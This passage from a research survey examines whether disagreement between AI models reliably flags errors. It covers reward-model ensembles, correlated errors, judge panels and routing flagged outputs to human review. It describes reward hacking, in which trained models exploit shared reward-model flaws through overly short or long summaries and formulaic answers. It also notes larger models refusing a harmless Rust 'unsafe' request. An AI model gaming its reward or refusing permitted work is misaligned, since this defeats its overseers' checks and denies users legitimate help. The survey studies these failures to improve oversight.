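These measurements apply to models of about the same ability. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that when abilities differ, the members' average loss no longer describes any one of them, and an ensemble with a lower loss than this average may still do worse than its best member.

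Suppose a strong model gives the right one of two tokens a probability of 0.9 and a weak model gives it 0.1. Their average loss is 1.20 and the combination's loss is 0.69, so the spread is 0.51. The strong model's own loss is only 0.11, which is the most it could improve on this token. The spread is nearly five times that, because most of it comes from the weak model's error. Spread therefore can't estimate the answering model's epistemic uncertainty when the models differ in capability.

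### Does disagreement disappear in large models?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes how scale could remove disagreement. Suppose networks from different training runs classify an unfamiliar image, and the probabilities they give one label have a standard deviation of 0.3. If each committee member is itself an average of 16 such networks, the standard deviation between members falls to 0.3/√16, or 0.075, even though the individual networks differ as much as before.

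Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers into committees of this kind and tested them on images from outside their training set. As the averages covered more networks, disagreement on the unfamiliar images collapsed and gradually became less useful for telling them apart from familiar ones.

A single wide network may average internally, as an ensemble does, since each layer adds up the outputs of many units. Kirsch trained networks of different widths on handwritten digits. The wider ones were about equally accurate but disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. In theory, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights, so they would not disagree on any input, including novel ones. Kirsch calls the link to real networks speculative and allows that other explanations could fit the results. Splitting a large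 network into varied parts and comparing the parts recovered some of the lost disagreement, which supports the idea that averaging had hidden it.

Disagreement can fall sharply without ruining the ranking of inputs. With the digit classifiers, the average difference in disagreement between clothing and digits shrank as the networks got wider, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. A fixed cut-off tuned on smaller models would work less well, because it would flag fewer and fewer outputs as the models grew.

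In language models, the decline so far looks gradual. If the fitted law for the Delphi models continued to hold, their spread at a trillion parameters would still be about 40% of its value at 9.7 billion.

### The cost of a shared training history

Training several large models from scratch is expensive. A common shortcut is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue training the copies separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this loses compared with fully separate runs. For their character models, a simple curve fits the results:

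share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

If two models share the first half of their training, the formula gives a loss of 63%. If they share the first 90%, the loss is 82%. Even if they share only the first tenth, the loss is about 31%.

The researchers didn't directly test models that split halfway through training. Their models split after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% or 62.5% of training, and the largest had 170 million parameters. On one set of held-out text, models that shared 12.5% of their training had 66–72% as much spread as models from separate runs, and those that shared 62.5% had 25–38% as much. It is unknown whether the same curve describes models thousands of times larger.

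LoRA reduces the spread even more. It adapts a trained model with fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices that modify their effect. Pairs of LoRA versions of one model had only a quarter to a half of the spread of copies whose weights were all free to change. On the held-out text, this was 9–18% of the spread of separate runs. The LoRA versions also used different optimiser settings from those copies, which may account for some of the reduction.

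An operator who compares two adaptations of the same base model should therefore expect them to disagree little, and can't take their agreement as a sign that the answers are right. The copies in these experiments continued training on the same data in a different order. Copies adapted to different data might disagree more.

Rewarding the models for disagreeing doesn't solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a copy to differ from the original, spread rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but nearly all of the increase came from making the models worse. Their average loss rose enough to cancel between 93% and 106% of the added spread.

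### Reward models that share pretraining

A shared training history matters especially for the reward models used to train language models. Training a language model to raise its score pushes it towards unusual outputs, some of which score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. This problem, called reward hacking, makes reward models a demanding test of disagreement on novel inputs, because training favours the outputs that the reward model overrates.

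In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size. They fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and writing summaries faithful to the source.

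On data like their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of several outputs, reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate its choice, while those from other runs scored it significantly lower. The gap didn't close in larger models. On the Reddit and conversation tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 outputs more than half the time.

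Agreement between the reward models also fell as a language model was trained against one of them, and it fell most between reward models with different pretraining. This fits the fourth premise, because the models agreed on familiar data and disagreed more as the outputs became more unusual. But an operator who compared only reward models from one pretraining run would have missed much of this disagreement.

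Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to score the language model's replies. Suppose one member gives an off-topic reply a score of 2 and the other four give it −1. The mean is −0.4 and the median is −1. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which penalises disagreement directly, gives −1.6. Any of these combined scores would stop the language model from exploiting the one mistaken member. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

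Most later work has tried to reduce the compute such ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that attach several output layers to one shared network, versions that use LoRA, and one that averages the parameters of several reward models. The shared-network and LoRA versions give up the separate pretraining that worked best here. Averaging the parameters produces a single model, which leaves no disagreement to measure.

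Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models didn't eliminate reward hacking. If all five models give a long, unhelpful reply a score of 1, then the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation are all 1, so none of these measures lowers the reply's score. Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases of such shared errors. Language models trained for faithfulness wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants fell back on formulaic answer formats. The reward models had different seeds but had learned from the same human choices and the same general collection of web text, which may be why they made the same mistakes. Training against the ensemble made these faults more common, because it discouraged outputs that only some models overrated and rewarded outputs that all of them overrated.

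## Shared mistakes: when the models agree and are wrong

A flag based on disagreement misses every error the models share. Engineers faced the same problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the majority's output is treated as correct. With only two versions, a difference triggers a safe response. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give the example of the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

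### Programs written separately

The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 10,000, both fail on only one input in 100 million.

To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

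Twenty-three programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and the other four were right on more than 99%. On some tests, eight programs failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the probability of any such test among a million would have been below one in ten billion, even if every program had failed as often as these figures allow.

Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Unclear instructions also commonly cause shared faults, but the researchers had rewritten the specification after an earlier trial exposed its ambiguities.

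The experiment overstates how many errors a comparison would miss. Each program produced 241 results per test and counted as failing if any of them was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same test with different outputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that found that using several versions gave useful gains in reliability even without independence.

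### Correcting similarity for accuracy

Two language models that are usually right will agree often simply because they give the same right answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that corrects for this on multiple-choice questions:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
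2. Work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, this chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).
3. Calculate CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike. The table shows two invented pairs of models answering four-option questions.

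| Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 81.3% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 60% | 33.3% | 0.40 |

The first pair agrees more often, but the second pair's mistakes are much more alike.

CAPA doesn't correct for question difficulty. In the earlier Rasch example, where half the questions were easy and half were too hard for both models, CAPA would be 0.74 even though the models' errors were independent on each question. We therefore can't tell from a high value why the models' errors coincide.

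Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 public models on two collections of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to prevent it. They doubt that question difficulty explains the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

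Faulty answer keys could explain some of the models' apparent shared errors. Suppose 4% of a test's questions have a wrong answer marked as right. Two models that both answer such a question correctly will appear to share an error. These questions can make up at most 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 40% for a model that scores 90%.

### Accuracy, developer and architecture

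*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and estimates how much different features of the pair affect that rate. On a leaderboard of 349 models hosted by Hugging Face, the average rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses among the wrong options. The table shows how much each feature added to the rate on that leaderboard and on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models.

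| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Picking a checking model from another developer therefore reduces agreement on errors only a little. On HELM, high accuracy mattered far more to this agreement than a shared developer. Developers' names can also be a poor guide to how similar two models' errors are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a connection between them. An operator would have discovered this only by comparing the two models' errors on questions with known answers.

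### Judges and the models they resemble

Shared mistakes are still a problem when the checking model is asked for a verdict. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% to 41%).

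All nine judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge. When the researchers held the answering model's accuracy fixed, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. This is likely because judges accept mistakes they would have made themselves, though the experiment shows only a correlation.

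Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates when an operator uses the checking model's answers as the answer key. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. The stronger gets 80 right and the weaker 60, including 55 that both get right. Both are wrong on 15 and give the same wrong answer on nine of those, so they agree on 64. The weaker model therefore scores 64 instead of 60 when graded against the stronger model's answers, and the stronger scores 64 instead of 80 when graded against the weaker model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this pattern in real models: judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

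### What a dissimilar weak model can teach

Dissimilar models are also more useful for training. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The larger models improved most on tasks where they and the smaller models made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

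The larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1% and reached 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. When trained on correct labels instead, they reached 86.3%. At least one of the two, the larger model trained this way or its small supervisor, was right on 89.2% of questions. So on 2.9% of all questions, the supervisor was right and the larger model was wrong even after the best available training.

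These averages give a rough estimate of how useful a weak model is as a checker. Only the supervisor is right on 2.9% of questions and only the larger model on 10%, so the two differ in correctness on 12.9%. Reviewing those questions would catch about a fifth of the larger model's errors, with a precision of 22%, compared with 13.7% for random review. A weaker model with different knowledge can therefore help find errors, but it still misses most of them.

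### How many votes a panel is worth

Operators sometimes use a whole panel of models, expecting their mistakes to cancel out. If n judges make independent errors, the variance of their average error is 1/n of a single judge's. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of a single judge's. The panel is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. To calculate ρ, researchers score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one on every item, and correlate the scores.

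Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges labelled items from MNLI, the sentence-implication test that Zhong and colleagues used, and the right answer was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.391, or 2.56, effective votes. Two judges are worth 1.44. Human annotators had less correlated errors and were worth 5.79 effective votes on the same data.

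The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation accounted for item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. Human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the gap than the simulation suggests.

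The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, so its unanimous answers were right 91% of the time. Independent judges would almost never all have chosen the same wrong answer.

Although the panel's best member chose answers just as well alone, disagreement among the judges still showed where errors were more likely. The majority was wrong on 280 items. A reviewer who read the 681 items on which the judges split would find 251 of those errors, compared with about 191 in a random selection of the same size.

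### Another provider or a weaker model

The problem persists in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses. The table gives the results for 400 comparisons with reference answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
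| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Frontier models from different companies made errors that were about as correlated as those of two Gemini models, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, so adding the small models doubled the effective number of votes.

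The cause of the correlation among frontier models' errors is uncertain. Adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed it, but the researchers measured difficulty by how well the small models did, and different items may be hard for frontier models. They also trained three small models with reinforcement learning on human preferences to test whether that kind of training makes errors more alike, but the correlation fell slightly.

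More effective votes don't necessarily save reviewers time. Suppose a frontier judge makes 1,000 choices and gets 80 wrong. If another frontier judge with the same accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56 checks it, the two differ on about 65 choices, and the first judge is wrong on 32 of those. If a small model with 66% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.07 checks it instead, the two differ on about 348 choices, and the frontier judge is wrong on 44. Checking with the small model catches 12 more errors, but reviewers have to look at more than five times as many choices.

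The average correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when only some of the judges share a weakness, it can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### Polling models about facts

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether collecting more votes makes answers more truthful when the answers can't be checked. Five open models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, each answering every question 25 times. The researchers combined the 125 votes per question in five ways, including a simple majority and a vote weighted by stated confidence. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

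One of the methods, designed for cases in which the majority is wrong, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg gets more votes than predicted. The method needs a minority who know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake, and there was rarely such a minority among the models. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of what the method recommended was right 80% of the time.

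Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiment used only 35 expert questions, all from Humanity's Last Exam, which was built from questions that leading models failed. With yes-or-no questions, this selects ones where models lean towards the wrong answer. The forecasting questions were about events after the models' training, so the models may have had no useful information, and voting can't create any even when errors are independent. With 100 questions in each of the other sets, the experiment could also have missed a gain of several points.

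Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found clearer evidence of shared habits when they showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a kappa (an agreement score that adjusts for each model's tendency to pick certain letters) of up to 0.35. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this agreement, so two models may agree on a question that neither can answer.

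The models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at finding the right answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the paper, suggests that agreement may even be a sign that a question needs extra checking. For an overseer, that means reviewing some unanimous answers too.

### Agreement as a confidence signal

Ding found that a model's majority answer was more likely to be right when the model repeated it more often, in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. But the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, and on GPQA the correlation was weakest for GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the main study. Having the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reason step by step reduced the error rate among its stable answers from 39% to 28%.

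Agreement between models from different companies had similar limits. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 67%. The rate expected by chance was 31%, given how often each model chose each letter when wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both missed, or 71%, compared with an expected 38%. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. On one question, every model chose D while the key listed B.

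### Forecasts and bad luck

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research that Spiro cites. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster.

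The definition of error inflates this figure. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from each forecast, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast the chance that a coin lands heads, and each chooses 40% or 60% at random. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both are too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so the correlation between their errors is 0.96.

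The human forecasts on Metaculus help estimate how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from luck. Their Brier score, the average squared error, was 0.084, while the variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.16. If all of the Metaculus community's error was unforeseeable, luck accounts for about half of the models' error variance and would produce a correlation of about 0.5 even if the models shared no avoidable mistakes.

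The rest of the correlation still suggests shared mistakes. On the same assumptions, the correlation between the avoidable parts of the models' errors is also about 0.5. This estimate is rough. The community could follow the news while a question was open, but the models saw only the question and its background, so more of their error may have been unavoidable. On the other hand, some outcomes were probably in their training data.

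All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't show this shared bias, because average errors don't affect it.

### Where consensus works

Agreement is a much better guide to the right answer in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared two ways of choosing one. Self-consistency takes the most common of the 12 answers. Cross-model consensus uses the answers that four models from different companies reached separately.

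| Test | Number of questions | Self-consistency | Cross-model consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% |

The difference on GPQA could be chance. Part of the gain elsewhere might come from the other models being better than Qwen. But Liu also compared panels matched for size and average accuracy, and panels of different models still beat one model sampled repeatedly by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024.

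The formula for effective votes helps explain why. The error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. Samples from one model can't be worth more than 1/0.68, or 1.47, effective votes, however many are drawn, whereas four different models are worth 1.66. Because 1.66 is still far below four, Liu's success doesn't contradict the evidence of shared errors.

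Whether disagreement identifies the wrong answers matters more for oversight. Liu's figures imply the following results if an operator accepts the panel's unanimous answers and reviews all the others.

| Test | Wrong panel answers | Answers sent to review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 15% | 27% | 91% |
| GPQA | 63% | 87% | 69% | 95% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54% | 52% | 77% | 74% |

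On MATH-500, a reviewer who read the answers on which the panel disagreed would find errors about six times as fast as one who read answers at random. On GPQA, recall is high only because the panel rarely agrees, and precision is barely better than random. On MMLU-Pro, the panel unanimously gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of all questions, so a quarter of its errors would not be flagged.

The scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are surprisingly low, which is a reason for some caution. In the questioning experiments by Sedoc and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got well over half of the GPQA questions right, but Liu's panel, which includes that model, got 37%. A short limit on answer length or a program that misread the answers could produce such scores. This problem affects the mathematics results less.

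Agreement also predicts correctness in code. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. Programs passed the remaining tests 95.2% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 52.9% when it split. Some unanimous programs still failed, consistent with Knight and Leveson's finding, but a disagreement was a good reason to look for a fault.

### Why some tasks suit agreement better

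A disagreement flag misses an error only when all the models give the same wrong answer, and error correlation doesn't measure how often that happens. Suppose all four models are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and on each of these, every model independently has a 30% chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer. All four give it on 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of these questions, so the flag misses it on fewer than one in a thousand of all questions. If the chance is 90%, the flag misses it on 6.6% of all questions.

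Models that get a calculation wrong tend to give different wrong answers, as in the earlier arithmetic tests, but they agree more often when the mistake comes from a habit that many models share. Liu examined the science questions that the whole panel got wrong and found such habits, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required something else.

The number of answer options does not reliably predict how much models' answers will vary. If four models guessed among only the wrong options, they would all choose the same one about once in 729 times on MMLU-Pro, which has nine wrong options, and once in 27 on GPQA, which has three. More options should therefore make unanimous errors rarer, but Liu attributes the high rate of these errors on MMLU-Pro to its ten options, on the grounds that they force wrong answers to coincide. Better explanations are tempting wrong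 options, faulty answer keys or the problem behind the low scores.

The value of agreement also depends on where the second model's answer comes from. If the model redoes a calculation, its result is new evidence. For a fact it can't look up, it has only what it learned in training, often from the same web pages as the first model.

In the experiments in *The Future of Facts*, models that learned a new answer to a question began to give it but still accepted the old one as correct. When a fact has changed, a checking model asked to judge the outdated answer might therefore approve it, but the same model would disagree and raise a flag if asked to answer the question itself.

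Agreement is more reliable when the input contains everything needed for the answer. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, decide whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet an expert who checked 100 of their unanimous verdicts found none wrong. The expert overturned 12 of 300 verdicts on which the judges had split.

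The researchers had generated each description to fit a particular label, and the expert checked only verdicts that matched it, so the 100 unanimous verdicts had support beyond the panel's agreement. Finding no errors in 100 verdicts is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. But this kind of check measures how often a panel is wrong when all its members agree, which disagreement can't reveal.

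## From flag to human review

The fifth premise is that the person who receives a flagged output can resolve the disagreement. Often the output needs no correction, usually because the checking model made the mistake. Sometimes neither model made a mistake, and a reviewer who looks for one wastes time.

### Disagreement when the answer is not wrong

Two models can disagree without either being wrong when a question has several right answers. For example, translators from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, render the word *dukkha* as "suffering", "stress" or "unsatisfactoriness". In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three models look for errors in AI translations from Pali and then checked 500 of their verdicts. The models had found a minor error in 170 of these translations, but Metzger, who has formal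 training in Pali, considered 96 of the 170 translations valid. A reviewer should compare each version with the source text and accept any that the text supports.

Other questions are ambiguous. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "study" could mean an investigation or the document that describes it. The next sentence mentions "the report", which resolves the ambiguity. A reviewer should therefore look for missing context first. If none resolves the ambiguity, the reviewer should ask the user what they meant or record the question as unanswerable.

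People may also disagree about values. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of one model, each told to emphasise a different concern, decide whether a platform should remove this comment: "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The copies told to emphasise harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those told to emphasise free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human raters also disagreed strongly about it. Knowing who "these people" are might or might not help. The reviewer should apply the platform's policy and, if it doesn't cover the comment, pass the comment to whoever writes the policy.

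The answer key an operator uses to test a model can be wrong. One key that Philippov and colleagues examined defined "week" in "dominated the talks for the past week" as a seven-day period starting on a Sunday. Three lexicographers and three frontier models all chose the sense that covers any seven days, so the reviewer should correct the key.

Before involving a person, an operator can run the checking model twice to catch some of its unstable verdicts. In tests reported in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judging model changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting that should make its output most repeatable.

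### How long the queue gets

On real questions, disagreement can be too common for people to review all of it. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking platform Lenz, had five leading models with web search rate 997 claims from its users on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". All five gave the same verdict on only 37% of the claims. An operator who compared just two of the models would send between 24% and 51% of claims to review, depending on the pair.

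Many of these differences were small, such as "True" against "Mostly True". Flagging only claims with verdicts at least two steps apart would shorten the queue from 632 claims to 232. Flagging only those rated both "True" and "False" would shorten it to 34. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so nobody knows how many errors each shorter queue would miss.

### Choosing what experts read

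Philippov and colleagues used disagreement to find errors in an answer key for 4,917 word-sense items. Having three professional lexicographers read every item would have cost too much, so eight versions of GPT-5.5 answered each one. An item went to review if at least six of them rejected the existing label. This rule selected 363 items, or 7%.

The lexicographers worked independently and could not see which sense was the old label or a model's choice, but the screen highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the automated systems had considered plausible, which may have influenced them. A sense became the new label if at least two of the three lexicographers chose it. The review corrected 211 labels (58% of those flagged), confirmed 96, and removed 56 items that the lexicographers could not answer or on which all three differed.

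Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that selecting items this way creates a bias. The 363 items are not a random sample, so their error rate can't be used to estimate the error rate of the other 4,554, which kept their labels without review. Comparing models on the reviewed items is also risky, because the models' own answers determined which items were reviewed. A label could change only where GPT-5.5 disputed it, so the corrections tend to move the key towards readings that language models prefer. A random audit would also have found wrong labels that the models accept. The researchers checked whether GPT-5.5 and its relatives led on the contested items and found that these models did not.

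Metzger's main experiment tested several ways of choosing Pali translations for review. Three models each translated 15,493 passages. The most direct measure of disagreement was the distance in meaning between one model's translation and the average of the other two. Reviewing the 20% of translations with the greatest distance would catch an estimated 40.9% of major errors. Choosing by source novelty, which is higher for passages with rare words and few stock phrases, would catch 48.7%. Source novelty doesn't depend on the translations, so it can be used to find passages that are likely to cause trouble, but not to tell which translations of them are wrong. A weighted combination would catch 60.6%, but only 8.9% of the flagged translations would contain a major error.

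A much better method was to have models read each translation beside the Pali and score it from 0 to 100. This doesn't measure disagreement, because a translation can get a low average score even when all the scorers agree. One panel had three models stronger than the translators. The other, a peer panel, had the translating models and one other model of similar ability, and no model scored its own work. The table gives results for 3,000 translations with a review budget of 10%.

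| Signal | Recall for major errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the stronger panel | 81.6% | 56.3% |
| Average score from the peer panel | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Gap between the stronger panel's highest and lowest scores | 45.9% | 31.7% |

The last row does measure disagreement, and it is the weakest of the three.

The stronger panel had an advantage, because its three models had also decided which translations contained major errors, with a published human translation to help them. On the 500 translations that Metzger labelled personally, reviewing 10% caught 47.3% of major errors with the stronger panel and 36.3% with the peer panel. Much of the drop from the earlier results comes from the sample, which contained 91 major errors. Only 50 translations could be reviewed, so no method could have caught more than 55%. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the review budget, also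 fell, from 0.970 to 0.924 for the stronger panel and from 0.885 to 0.789 for the peer panel.

Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, treats disagreement as a measure of review workload. The audit covered 56,198 web pages and used models to find passages that might need medical, legal or editorial review. On 182 such cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different labels 44 times. In 37 of the 44, one model's label called for a source check and the other's marked the case as hardly worth reviewing. Möller treats all 44 as cases for people to decide rather than as errors, and gives no precision because no specialist had ruled on them. A case may still need review when the models agree, because the page and both models may predate a change in the law.

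### Faults in the rules

Disagreement can also reveal a fault in the rules that models are supposed to follow, which some developers write down in a model specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

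Twelve frontier models of the time answered the requests. Another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. The disagreement score was the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve answers. The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or doubtful.

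| Requests (1,000 of each kind) | At least one answer failed | All five answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five models respond in different ways and every response breaks a rule, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one such case, helping the user would have broken a safety rule, while refusing would have broken the rule to assume good intentions. A reviewer can't fix this by correcting the output, so the case should go to the people who write the specification. They may be able to settle many similar requests with one clarification.

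Even so, about 95% of the requests in the last row had at least one answer that passed. Some disagreements came from ordinary mistakes. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

The judges' disagreements showed where the specification's wording was unclear. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen Z slang, and the answering model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal acceptable, as polite pushback in the user's interest. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation, because the specification lets users transform text they supply. A human reviewer using the same specification could defend either reading.

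Comparing models would miss a fault in the rules when all the models respond alike. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their answers gave no sign that two rules in the specification conflict on this request. Zhang and colleagues consider the refusals a violation of the rule to present any point on the spectrum of opinion, but the specification also asks for factual accuracy.

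### The form of a disagreement

Wawer and Chudziak argue that the form of a disagreement matters more than its amount. In their method, five copies of a model each write down a verdict and the reasons for it, and a program measures how similar the reasons are. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) sets out a default action for each combination of same or different verdicts and similar or different reasons. The table adds results from their later test on 1,000 social media comments, in which verdicts counted as the same if at least four copies agreed. Human disagreement scores range from 0 to 1.

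| Reasons | Verdicts | Default action | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Accept, and keep the different reasons | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | Accept | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | Send to a person | 127 | 0.81 |

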